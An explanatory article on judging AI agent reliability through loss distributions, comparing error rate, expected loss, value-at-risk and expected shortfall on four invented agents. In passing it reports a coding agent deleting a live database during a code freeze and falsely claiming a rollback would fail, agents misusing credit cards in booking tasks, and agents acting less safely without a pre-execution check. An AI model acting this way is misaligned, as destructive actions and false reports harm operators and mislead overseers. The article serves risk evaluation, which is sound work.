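# Tail risk measures and mean error rates for judging the reliability of AI agents

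## How an agent's errors become a distribution of losses

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, editing records or making payments. Some of its mistakes do far more harm than others. A misspelt field in a customer's file takes a minute to correct, while a payment to the wrong account may never be recovered. Judging whether an agent is reliable enough to use therefore requires a way to combine errors of unequal severity. The simplest measure is the error rate, the share of attempts that go wrong. The expected loss is the average loss per attempt. Tail risk measures, which banks and insurers use for rare and large losses, describe how bad the worst few per cent of attempts are. A worst-case bound is a limit that the loss cannot exceed under stated assumptions. All these measures start from a loss distribution, which is the possible losses together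 with their probabilities, but the same two agents can rank in opposite orders under different measures.

### Agents, runs and errors

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that receive high-level instructions in ordinary language, form plans and then act with little or no human oversight. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word for a language model together with its harness, the software that feeds it inputs, handles its tool calls and returns the results. A test of an agent therefore tests both, and the same model in a different harness counts as a different agent when measuring losses.

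A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from instruction to end state. Anthropic calls this a trial and distinguishes its transcript, which records every step, from its outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, a flight-booking agent may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The same agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another, so measuring how often each outcome occurs requires multiple runs.

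An error is a run that goes wrong, but applying this definition requires a choice, because failing the task and doing harm are separate. An agent may give up and change nothing, or finish the task but expose a password file along the way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that accuracy, the main metric in most benchmarks, does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files. They score how often an agent violates a constraint separately from how severe the violations are, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. This is an improvement on pass and fail, but the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. A wrong refund of $100 and a wiped database that costs $1,000,000 differ by a factor of 10,000, far more than these weights can represent.

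### Putting a price on a run

*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) defines a loss function that assigns a number to each trace, the record of what the agent did. The agent's behaviour is partly random, so its traces have a probability distribution, and applying the loss function to them gives a distribution of losses. To estimate this distribution, a tester runs the agent on tasks drawn from the kind of work it will do, assigns a dollar loss to each run and counts how often each loss occurs. If 985 of 1,000 runs cost nothing, 14 cost $100 each and one costs $5,000, the estimated distribution gives a 98.5% probability to a loss of zero, 1.4% to $100 and 0.1% to $5,000.

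Most of the difficulty in turning errors into losses lies in pricing them. Money is the usual unit because it lets a tester add the loss from a refund to the loss from an outage, but some harms are hard to express in money. Trout and colleagues estimate that wrongful death suits against AI companies could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each, but a settlement reflects the defendant's resources as well as the harm. A hospital might prefer to count affected patients, and a data centre might prefer to count hours of downtime. Changing the unit can by itself change how agents rank. An agent that deletes 10,000 test records looks worse than one that deletes 50 medical files if the tester counts records, but far better if the tester counts patients.

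Prices also depend on where the agent works. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) price agent failures for insurance by assigning losses to a combination of customer, task and trace instead of to a product. The same write action can be harmless in one customer's account, costly for a software company and catastrophic in a financial workflow. In their simulated portfolio, a single premium for everyone made customers with little at stake overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial deployments received an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. No claims history exists for agents, so the researchers set the severities by rule, and the direction of the mispricing is therefore more credible than the amounts. A loss distribution thus describes an agent in a particular deployment, and moving the agent changes the distribution even if its behaviour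 stays the same.

Losses also differ in who bears them. Trout and colleagues separate first-party losses, where an agent damages the insured business's own systems, data or reputation, from liability for harm to customers, partners and the public. Courts can shift a loss from one party to another, as when Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Contracts can also shift losses. Xu and colleagues note that providers often disclaim consequential damages, which leaves users to cover them.

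Insurance splits a loss along its length. In a simplified version of the payout rule in Xu and colleagues, for a loss S, a deductible D and a limit C, the insurer pays

min(max(S − D, 0), C).

With a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $250,000, the insurer pays nothing on a loss of $100. On a loss of $1,000,000 it pays $250,000, and the operator bears the remaining $750,000. The insurer's loss distribution therefore ends at $250,000 per run, while the operator's still has a long tail, shifted down by $250,000. If the operator cannot pay its share, whoever was harmed bears the unpaid part.

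### A deleted database, before and after recovery

The size of a recorded loss can depend heavily on when it is counted, as an incident in July 2025 shows. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an AI coding agent from the development platform Replit when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to alter the live system. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the event to 18 July. Much of the account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable. The agent's output also included a false statement that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

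Fortune does not report the size of the loss. Because the data was recovered, the loss consists of the hours of repair and the cost of the interruption, but it would have included months of work if the data had been unrecoverable. Bank regulation has settled definitions of loss. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, part of the international rules on bank capital, defines gross loss as the loss before recoveries of any type and net loss as the loss after them. A recovery in this sense is money or another economic benefit that arrives later from a third party, such as an insurer, and it reduces the loss only once the bank has received it. Gross loss includes repair costs and legal fees that stem directly from the event, but not the cost of later system upgrades.

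Under these definitions, restoring Lemkin's data kept the gross loss small rather than counting as a recovery. That treatment is right for an operator's accounts, but it may make the agent look more reliable than it is. The agent deleted the data and did not restore it, and another customer without a working rollback would have had the full loss. A tester can record both the actual loss and the loss that would have followed without restoration, though the second figure requires some guesswork.

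The features that decide such a figure recur across deployments. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, a test of how agents respond to risk, name six of them:

- harm intensity: how damaging the action's direct output is, as with a transfer of $500,000 against one of $500;
- scale: how many people, files or services the action touches directly;
- target susceptibility: how sensitive or defenceless the affected party is, as with health records against operational logs;
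- system dependency: how much else relies on the affected component;
- oversight: whether anyone or anything can stop the action before it takes effect;
- reversibility: whether the damage can be undone, as with a soft-deleted file against confidential data that has become public.

Oversight differs from the other five because it determines whether a bad action goes through at all. It also affected the agents' behaviour. When Shang and colleagues removed the check before execution, models acted unsafely in 45 of the 86 cases where they had acted safely in the original scenario. The researchers labelled actions safe or unsafe without assigning monetary losses, and they tested only an agent's next decision from a fixed point, so the result applies to single actions and not to the cost of whole runs.

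That distinction leads to the last choice, the accounting unit, which could be an action, a run or a year. An agent might copy a customer table into a temporary folder at step 5 and make the folder public at step 30. If a tester scores each action separately, the first counts as no loss and the second looks like a change of settings. The loss appears when the tester scores the whole run. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) therefore adds up safety costs over the entire trace of a workflow. The Basel Committee works with annual losses over ten years, and yearly totals can behave quite differently from losses in single runs. Its rules also set a minimum threshold of €20,000 per event, so a record kept that way would omit an agent's $100 mistakes, however many there were.

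### Quantiles and heavy tails

A quantile marks a position in an ordered list of losses. Suppose seven of ten runs cost nothing and the other three cost $20, $50 and $400. The 80% quantile is $20, the smallest amount that at least 80% of the runs do not exceed. The 90% quantile is $50, and the 70% quantile is zero. The tail of the distribution is the part beyond a high quantile that the analyst chooses.

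Tails differ in how quickly probability falls as the loss grows. If every additional $1,000 halves the chance of a loss at least that large, a loss above $20,000 is about a thousand times rarer than one above $10,000. This is an exponential tail, and very large losses hardly matter in it. In a power law the probability falls by a constant factor each time the loss doubles:

P(L > x) ∝ x^(−a).

Here L is the loss, x a threshold and a the tail index. Doubling the threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^a, and a tenfold increase divides it by 10^a. Suppose one run in 1,000 loses more than $1,000. With a = 2, one in 100,000 loses more than $10,000 and one in ten million loses more than $100,000. With a = 1, these probabilities are one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. A smaller index therefore means a heavier tail. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) states the condition as a limit,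 in which x^a · P(L > x) approaches a positive constant as x grows. The law therefore applies only to large losses, and small losses can follow any distribution.

The index a also determines whether an average exists. If we divide the tail into bands, from $1,000 to $10,000, from $10,000 to $100,000 and so on, losses in each band are ten times larger than in the one before and 10^a times rarer, so each band contributes 10^(1−a) times as much to the average loss. At a = 2, each band adds a tenth of what the previous one added, and the total is finite. At a = 1, every band adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit if the bands have no upper end. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) calls power laws with an index of 1 or less extremely heavy-tailed for this reason. Below 2, the variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite even if the average exists, as *Emergence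 of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) sets out in its definitions.

Some definitions of a heavy tail require an index below 2, while others require only that the tail fall more slowly than any exponential. For agents, it is more useful to adopt a looser definition, in which very large losses are rare but common enough to make up much of the total. An agent cannot lose an infinite amount, because the accounts and systems within its reach are finite, and *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) stresses that most observed power laws hold only over a limited range of sizes. Only the fitted curve can have an infinite average. In practice, an infinite average means that the largest possible losses dominate the actual average, wherever the cut-off lies.

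Whether agents' losses have a heavy tail is unsettled. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for insurers with an interest in the answer, estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. But the worst single losses seem to have grown, from a refund in 2022 to a lawsuit in 2025 over tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts. They conclude that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody works to control the extremes. The evidence is thin, because by their own account the incident data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and the two cases involve a chatbot and a search feature that produced false text, not agents that took actions. Rising use would also increase the largest loss on record even if the distribution had not changed, because there are more chances for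 a large loss.

### Four invented agents

Using the same example for every measure allows a fair comparison. Suppose a retailer is choosing between four agents to handle refunds, supplier payments and customer records. Loss means the retailer's gross loss per run, in dollars. All the figures are invented.

| Agent | Runs that lose $100 | Runs with a larger loss | All other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
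| A | 10% | none | $0 |
| B | 1.9% | 0.1% lose $5,000 | $0 |
| C | 0.99% | 0.01% lose $1,000,000 | $0 |
| D | none | 0.001% lose $50,000 | $0 |

Agent A often issues a small refund in error but never does anything worse. Agent B makes that mistake less often, but in one run in 1,000 it pays a supplier twice. Agent C makes the refund mistake even less often, but in one run in 10,000 it permanently destroys the customer database. Agent D's only error is sending a large payment to the wrong account, which it does in one run in 100,000.

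Each of these distributions has a largest possible loss, so none of them has a tail index in the mathematical sense. Agent C's distribution resembles a heavy-tailed one only because it includes one extreme value. The retailer in the example also knows every probability exactly, which no operator of a real agent does.

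## Error rate and expected loss

The retailer can compare its four agents most simply by counting errors, regardless of what each error costs. The error rate is 10% for Agent A, 2% for Agent B (1.9% plus 0.1%), 1% for Agent C and 0.001% for Agent D. D therefore looks best and A worst. C, which sometimes destroys the customer database, comes second.

### Why benchmarks count errors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Most agent benchmarks report the share of attempts that succeed, called the success rate or accuracy. If every failed task counts as an error, the error rate is 100% minus this figure. The main advantage of the success rate is that a program can compute it. In τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated airline and shop customers, the program compares the final database with the one a correct run would produce. In GAIA, a set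 of questions that require web browsing, code and file handling, it compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Nobody has to decide what a wrong refund costs. The success rate also settles after fairly few runs, because each run can change it by no more than that run's share of the total. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who criticise the reliance on accuracy, grant that it gives developers a clear target.

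Faults in the test also affect the measured error rate. Rabanser and colleagues report that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench had faults such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions, so an agent could act correctly and still fail. Leaked answers lower the measured rate. On their results website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers describe several ways agents could reach GAIA's answers during a test, including through a file in a directory the agent could open and through copies on public websites.

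Two agents with the same error rate can fail in different patterns. An agent that fails 40% of its runs may fail the same 40% of tasks every time, in which case the operator can give those tasks to a person. It may instead have a 40% chance of failing each task, which leaves no particular set of tasks to hand over. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency on a task separately from its error rate, as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five.

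For an operator with money at stake, the larger gap in the error rate is that it leaves out severity. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate this with two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. The first sometimes misnames a folder, which takes seconds to correct. The second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwritten a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. Some damage is never counted as an error. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) documents previously unreported cases of agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks, which researchers found by using a language model to search the agents' logs. The conference version (2026) states that evaluations rarely detect or penalise actions that would be catastrophic in deployment.

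A tester can partly fix this by counting only errors above a chosen severity. Aviation regulators similarly sort failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If the retailer counts only runs that lose more than $1,000, the rates become zero for A, 0.1% for B, 0.01% for C and 0.001% for D, and A moves from last place to first. With a threshold of $10,000, B's rate also falls to zero. The ranking now depends on the threshold, and all losses above it still count the same, whether they are $50,000 or $1,000,000.

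### Weighting each loss by its probability

The expected loss multiplies every possible loss by its probability and adds the results:

E[L] = Σ pᵢ · lᵢ.

Here lᵢ is a possible loss from one run and pᵢ is its probability. For Agent B, 1.9% of $100 is $1.90 and 0.1% of $5,000 is $5, which makes $6.90 per run. For Agent C, 0.99% of $100 is $0.99 and 0.01% of $1,000,000 is $100, which makes $100.99. The same figure equals the error rate times the average loss per error, so the two measures fit into one table:

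| Agent | Error rate | Average loss per error | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $100 | $10.00 |
| B | 2% | $345 | $6.90 |
| C | 1% | $10,099 | $100.99 |
| D | 0.001% | $50,000 | $0.50 |

D remains the best agent, but C drops from second place to last, with an expected loss ten times that of A.

The error rate hides rare disasters, as critics often say of averages in general, but the expected loss reflects them. The error rate averages scores of 1 for each run that contains an error and 0 for each run that does not, so a destroyed database adds no more to it than a wrong refund. The expected loss averages dollars, and 99% of C's expected loss comes from one run in 10,000. If the database were worth $10,000,000, C's expected loss would rise to $1,000.99 per run while its error rate stayed at 1%.

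### What expected loss is good for

Expected losses can be added across runs. Over 100,000 runs a year, the expected total is 100,000 times the expected loss per run, or $1,000,000 for A, $690,000 for B, about $10,100,000 for C and $50,000 for D. This holds even if the runs influence one another, for example when one run's mistake in a customer record causes an error in the next. The retailer can also add the expected losses of agents that do different jobs to get the expected total for the whole business.

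Expected loss is in dollars, so the retailer can compare it with the money an agent saves, which an error rate alone does not allow. Suppose each run saves $12 of staff time. The retailer then gains an average of $2 per run from A, $5.10 from B and $11.50 from D, but loses $88.99 per run from C. The same calculation shows whether a safeguard is worth its price. If a confirmation step costs $1 per run and prevents the loss of the database, it reduces C's expected loss by $100 per run, and C becomes worth using, with an average gain of $10.01. A review that also costs $1 per run and halves the number of wrong refunds would save $5 per run for A but only about $0.50 for C, so it is worth buying for A but not for C.

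With enough runs, the expected loss is also a forecast of the average loss that the retailer actually bears. By the law of large numbers, that average approaches the expected loss as runs accumulate, provided the runs are independent and the tail is not too heavy. The number of runs needed differs enormously between agents. The typical gap between the average and the expected loss is the standard deviation of a single run's loss divided by the square root of the number of runs. For A the standard deviation is $30, so after 900 runs the average is typically within about $1 of the expected $10. For C it is about $10,000, and reaching the same relative accuracy takes about 980,000 runs. After only 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that C has never destroyed the database, in which case its average loss is about $1. Otherwise the average is at least $1,000. Neither is close to the expected $100.99,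 which is still correct as an average over many retailers.

The other two conditions can also fail. If a software update makes every copy of an agent misread the same field, thousands of errors occur at once, and more runs do not average them out. If the tail index is 1 or less, the losses have no finite average to approach. If the retailer has to estimate expected loss from tests, a test that includes no disaster will give far too low an estimate for C.

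### A safety score with capped weights

Rabanser and colleagues applied the idea of expected loss to real agents in a study they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known faults. The researchers computed twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs agree, robustness whether the agent copes with rephrased instructions and failing tools, and predictability whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that failures have limited consequences. Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little.

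For the safety metrics, another language model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run and looked for breaches of set constraints. On τ-bench these included changing a booking without permission, refunding the wrong amount and skipping an identity check. The model graded severity from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the grades into the three weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Only the worst violation in a run counts. The safety score is

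1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where the second factor is the average weight among the runs that contain a violation. Runs without one have a weight of zero, so the product is simply the average weight over all runs. The safety score is therefore 1 minus an expected loss, with severity weights in place of dollars.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page lists a compliance of 0.936 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning that 93.6% of runs had no violation. The model's harm score, 1 minus the average weight of the violations, is 0.400. The probability of a violation is therefore 6.4% and the average weight is 0.6, so the safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962.

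On τ-bench, the newest models broke constraints much less often than older ones, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. Across both benchmarks, safety scores on Princeton's tracker range from 0.77 to 1.00, and the lowest-scoring agent also has the lowest accuracy, 16.7%. Rabanser and colleagues report that most violations were low or moderate in severity and that severe ones were rare. GPT-5.5's scores allow a rough check of how rare. Its violating runs have an average severity weight of 0.6, and no violation outside the top class weighs more than 0.5, so at least a fifth of those runs must be in the top class, or about 1.3% of all runs. At that rate, an airline with 10,000 requests a day would have about 130 such runs daily, although 26 test tasks are a poor sample of an airline's work.

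The grades may also be inaccurate, and Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on a language model as judge among the study's limitations. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean run in 100, it would roughly double the apparent violation rate of an agent whose true rate is 1%. The conversion of grades into weights is also lenient. The judge's instructions class a grade between 6 and 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but such a grade receives only the medium weight.

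The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues explain that safety violations are "inherently a *tail phenomenon*". An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look acceptable if its safety score were averaged with the others. They therefore treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

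This reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to the safety score, which is already an average. The agent in the paper's example scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99. The two components distinguish these agents, since the first has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm score of 0, and the second has 0.96 and 0.75. Anyone who uses the safety score should therefore read both components as well.

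Published results contain similar cases. Two agents on the tracker share a compliance of 0.96 and a safety score of 0.98, but their harm scores are 0.71 and 0.45, so the second agent's violations were almost twice as severe on average. An agent in the earlier results on Princeton's *Safety on GAIA* page has a safety score of 1.00 and a harm score of 0.33, which is possible only if about a third or more of its violating runs were in the top class. The third-ranked agent on Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, original)* page, which includes the faulty tasks, has a harm score of 0.21, so by the same reasoning more than half of its violating runs were in the top class.

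The cap on the weights distorts the scores more than the averaging does. Suppose a tester scores the retailer's agents this way, with the low weight for a $100 refund, the medium weight for a $5,000 double payment and the high weight for the two largest losses. A scores 0.975, B 0.9948, C 0.9974 and D 0.99999. The error rate ranks the agents in the same order, with C second, even though this score uses the formula for an expected loss. If the weights were proportional to dollars, the destroyed database would have a weight of 2,500 instead of 1. C's score would then fall to about 0.75, and C would rank last.

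With capped weights, the tester needs no prices, and a single absurd grade from the judge cannot dominate the result. An uncapped average can depend almost entirely on one uncertain price: if the retailer values its database at $100,000 instead of $1,000,000, C's expected loss falls from $100.99 to $10.99, close to A's. Reporting the frequency of each severity class would avoid the choice between a cap and a doubtful price. In Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same group similarly asked the US standards agency NIST to recommend that evaluators report worst-case outcomes and the distribution of failure severity as well as average performance.

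### Probability times consequence

Rabanser and colleagues call the product of probability and severity the classical formulation of risk and cite Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) for it. But Kaplan and Garrick reject "probability times consequence" as misleading and prefer "probability *and* consequence". For a single scenario, they argue, the product equates an unlikely large loss with a likely small one. An agent that loses $100 in every run, for example, has the same expected loss as one that loses $1,000,000 in one run out of 10,000. The retailer would notice the first agent's fault within minutes and could switch it off at little cost. The second might work well for a year and then bankrupt the business in one run.

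Kaplan and Garrick define risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each set of answers forms a triplet of scenario, probability and consequence, and the risk is the full set of triplets. Agent C's risk consists of a wrong refund (0.99%, $100) and a destroyed database (0.01%, $1,000,000). To draw this as a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by consequence and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The resulting risk curve shows the probability of losing at least x for every amount x. The expected loss is the mean of this curve, but Kaplan and Garrick insist that the risk is the whole curve.

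The risk curves of two agents can cross. Agent A is more likely than agent C to lose at least $100 (10% versus 1%) but less likely to lose at least $1,000 (zero versus 0.01%). Neither agent is riskier at every size of loss, so any single number used to rank them depends on a judgement about how much a large loss matters compared with a small one.

Kaplan and Garrick show how to make that judgement explicit. The analyst chooses a function U(x) for how bad a loss of x is, and averages it over the probabilities. The error rate, the capped score and the expected loss are all such averages. For the error rate, U is 1 for every loss. For the capped score, U rises in steps and stops at 1, and for the expected loss, U is the loss itself. A retailer that could not survive losing its database could choose a function that rises faster than the loss, so that the average counts the disaster more heavily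 than its dollar value. Kaplan and Garrick warn that any such reduction discards a great deal of information. They wonder whether it would be better to show the decision-maker both curves and ask whether the safer design is worth its extra cost.

Their position is closer to the case for expected loss than this warning suggests. They hold that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that people can only choose between options, each with costs, benefits and risks. An option with a larger risk may be the right choice if its benefit is large enough. The retailer makes this comparison when it weighs $12 of saved staff time against the expected loss. The disagreement is about whether the comparison should represent the risk as one number.

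They add that even a single curve is not enough, because its probabilities are themselves uncertain, and they propose a family of curves to express that uncertainty. They also assign a probability to a category of scenarios that nobody has thought of. Without this category, the expected loss leaves such scenarios out of the sum, which amounts to giving them a probability of zero. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later argued more strongly that risk is not a number, a curve or a vector, because none of these is big enough in general to contain it.

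The 1981 paper is therefore poor support for a score that is a single product. Rabanser and colleagues report compliance and harm separately, which preserves more of what Kaplan and Garrick wanted, but their harm score is still an average. A harm score of 0.5 could come from an agent whose violations are all of medium severity, or from one with two-thirds of its violations minor and one-third in the top class.

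## Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve shows how likely a run is to lose at least a given amount. To find value-at-risk (VaR), an analyst chooses a probability, such as 1%, and looks up the corresponding loss on the curve. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the cases beyond that point. Both measures come from finance, where a portfolio's daily loss can take almost any value. Most agent runs cause no loss, and the rest may cause one of only a few amounts, so some formulas that work for portfolios give badly wrong answers for agents.

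### A threshold for the worst 1%

VaR at a level α is the α-quantile of the loss, the smallest amount that the loss does not exceed with a probability of at least α:

VaR_α = min{x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α}.

According to *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), analysts commonly set the level at 90%, 95% or 99%. To find an agent's 99% VaR, the retailer sorts the possible losses from smallest to largest and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches 99%. The loss at that point is the VaR. For Agent A, the total is 90% at $0 and 100% at $100, so VaR is $100. For B, the total is 98% at $0 and 99.9% at $100, so VaR is also $100. At $0, the total is already exactly 99% for C and 99.999% for D, so both have a VaR of $0.

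By this measure C is as good as D. C's VaR would still be $0 if the destroyed database were worth $1 billion, because VaR is only the loss at which the worst 1% of runs begin. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall* that VaR is the minimum loss in the worst cases, and they find it strange that risk managers ask for this figure more than any other. A developer can also improve an agent's VaR by making the agent worse. If an update turned Agent A into Agent C, with fewer wrong refunds but an occasional destroyed database, VaR would fall from $100 to $0 while the expected loss rose from $10 to $100.99.

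C's VaR is also fragile, because exactly 99% of its runs cost nothing. A slightly higher error rate would raise its VaR to $100, and a definition that takes the upper end of the possible quantiles instead of the lower end already gives $100. More testing does not resolve the ambiguity. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) note in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that in such a case the usual estimate does not converge as the sample grows, but keeps returning to both ends of the range.

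VaR has some advantages. It doesn't require a price for the worst losses, so a retailer can calculate it without knowing whether its database is worth $100,000 or $10,000,000. It depends only on the order of the losses, so it also works with severity grades that have no monetary value. An operator can also use it to set a reserve that a run's loss will exceed at most 1% of the time. An operator who loses the whole business when a loss exceeds the reserve may not care how much larger the loss gets. Customers and suppliers do care because they bear the unpaid part, so VaR suits the operator's interests better than theirs.

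### The average of the worst 1%

ES is the average of all the quantiles above the threshold:

ES_α = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1.

For Agent B, the quantile is $100 at levels from 99% to 99.9% and $5,000 above that. In the worst 1% of its runs, nine-tenths lose $100 and one-tenth lose $5,000, so the average loss is $90 + $500 = $590. In C's worst 1%, 99% of runs lose $100 and 1% lose $1,000,000, so the average is $99 + $10,000 = $10,099. In D's worst 1%, one run in 1,000 loses $50,000 and the rest lose nothing, so the average is $50.

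| Agent | Expected loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10.00 | $100 | $100 |
| B | $6.90 | $100 | $590 |
| C | $100.99 | $0 | $10,099 |
| D | $0.50 | $0 | $50 |

The database now accounts for 99% of C's figure. ES is never lower than VaR at the same level, so a limit on ES also limits VaR.

Many authors call ES conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or tail value-at-risk. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) uses it to rank language models, and *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to limit toxic and misleading text. The second paper's method generates several candidate answers, discards those that an automatic scorer rates above a cutoff, and sets the cutoff so that the CVaR of human ratings stays below a chosen limit. Chen, Shen and colleagues reject quantiles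 such as VaR because they often underestimate the risk in the tail. Their ratings have a fixed maximum, but an agent's dollar losses may have no maximum that the operator knows.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to compute ES without computing VaR first:

ES_α = min over t of { t + E[(L − t)⁺] / (1 − α) }.

Here (L − t)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it does not. At the 99% level, the formula adds 100 times the average excess to t. For Agent B, t = $0 gives $690, t = $100 gives $100 + $490 = $590, and t = $200 gives $680. The minimum is at t = $100, which is B's VaR. For Agent C, every t from $0 to $100 gives the minimum of $10,099, and C's VaR is ambiguous over the same range. In general, VaR is the smallest t that reaches the minimum, so one calculation yields both VaR and expected shortfall.

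The expression in braces is convex in t, so a computer searching for its minimum cannot get stuck at a false one. With test data, the tester replaces the expectation with an average over runs. Rockafellar and Uryasev also use the formula to search over decisions, such as how to divide money between large US companies, government bonds and small companies. A retailer could search in the same way for the spending limits that give an agent the lowest ES. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if losses follow a normal distribution, minimising ES, VaR or the variance selects the same portfolio among those with equal expected returns. The choice between these measures therefore matters only when losses are not normal, and the losses of the retailer's agents are far from normal.

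### A shortcut that fails for agents

A common shortcut is to compute ES as the average loss in runs where the loss is at least the VaR, E[L | L ≥ VaR]. This is correct for continuous loss distributions, because exactly 1% of runs have losses at or above the 99% VaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev assume continuity in their 1999 paper and leave other distributions for later work.

For an agent that usually causes no loss, the shortcut can be wrong by a factor of 100. Agent C's VaR is $0, and every run loses at least $0, so the shortcut averages over all runs and gives the expected loss of $100.99 instead of $10,099. For D it gives $0.50 instead of $50. For B it averages over the 2% of runs that lose $100 or more, which gives $345 instead of $590. Averaging only over runs that lose strictly more than the VaR happens to give the right figure for C, but it gives $5,000 instead of $590 for B and $50,000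 instead of $50 for D.

The remedy in Acerbi and Tasche's 2001 paper is to fix the number of runs instead of the size of the loss. A tester with 10,000 runs sorts them and averages the 100 largest losses, even if the next run on the list lost just as much as the hundredth. With known probabilities, the equivalent step is to subtract the surplus:

ES_α = { E[L; L ≥ VaR] − VaR · (P(L ≥ VaR) − (1 − α)) } / (1 − α).

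The first term is the contribution to the expected loss from runs at or above the VaR. For B it is $6.90, but these are 2% of all runs, and expected shortfall covers only the worst 1%. Subtracting the extra 1% times the $100 VaR leaves $5.90, and dividing by 0.01 gives an expected shortfall of $590.

The mistake is easier to make because the names are inconsistent. In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, Acerbi (2001) uses "Conditional Value at Risk" (CVaR) for the shortcut and warns that it differs from ES. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) use the same name for Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum and prove that it equals ES for every distribution, including those with jumps. Readers of a published CVaR for an agent should check which formula produced it.

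### Coherence and adding up risks

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For agents' losses, they are:

- monotonicity: if one agent never loses more than another in the same circumstances, its risk is no higher;
- translation invariance: if every run costs a further $5, the risk rises by $5;
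- positive homogeneity: if every loss doubles, the risk doubles;
- subadditivity: the risk of two deployments together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

The error rate does not qualify, because it stays the same when every loss doubles. VaR has the first three properties but not subadditivity. Suppose the retailer runs two independent deployments, each with a 0.7% chance of losing $1 million in a month. Each has a 99.3% chance of losing nothing, so its 99% VaR is $0. The chance that neither loses anything is 0.993², or about 98.6%. This is below 99%, so their combined 99% VaR is $1 million.

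The ES of each deployment is 0.7% of $1 million divided by 1%, or $700,000. For the two together, the worst 1% of months consists of the 0.0049% of all months in which both fail and lose $2 million in total, plus 0.9951% in which only one fails and loses $1 million. The combined ES is the average of these losses, about $1.005 million, which is less than the $1.4 million sum of the separate ES values. The shortcut fails this test as badly as VaR does, giving $7,000 for each deployment and about $1.004 million for both.

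A company that uses VaR to set reserves department by department can hold too little overall. Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank whose branches each hold enough capital for their own risk, while the bank as a whole does not. If ten departments each had an independent deployment like the retailer's, every department would report a VaR of $0 and hold no reserve, although the company would have a 6.8% chance of at least one $1 million loss in a month.

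Minimising VaR can also lead a retailer to choose the more dangerous arrangement. Suppose both deployments run the same software, and a shared fault makes them fail together with a probability of 0.7%. The combined loss is then either $2 million or nothing, and its 99% VaR is $0, compared with $1 million when the deployments fail independently. However, the shared fault raises ES from about $1.005 million to $1.4 million.

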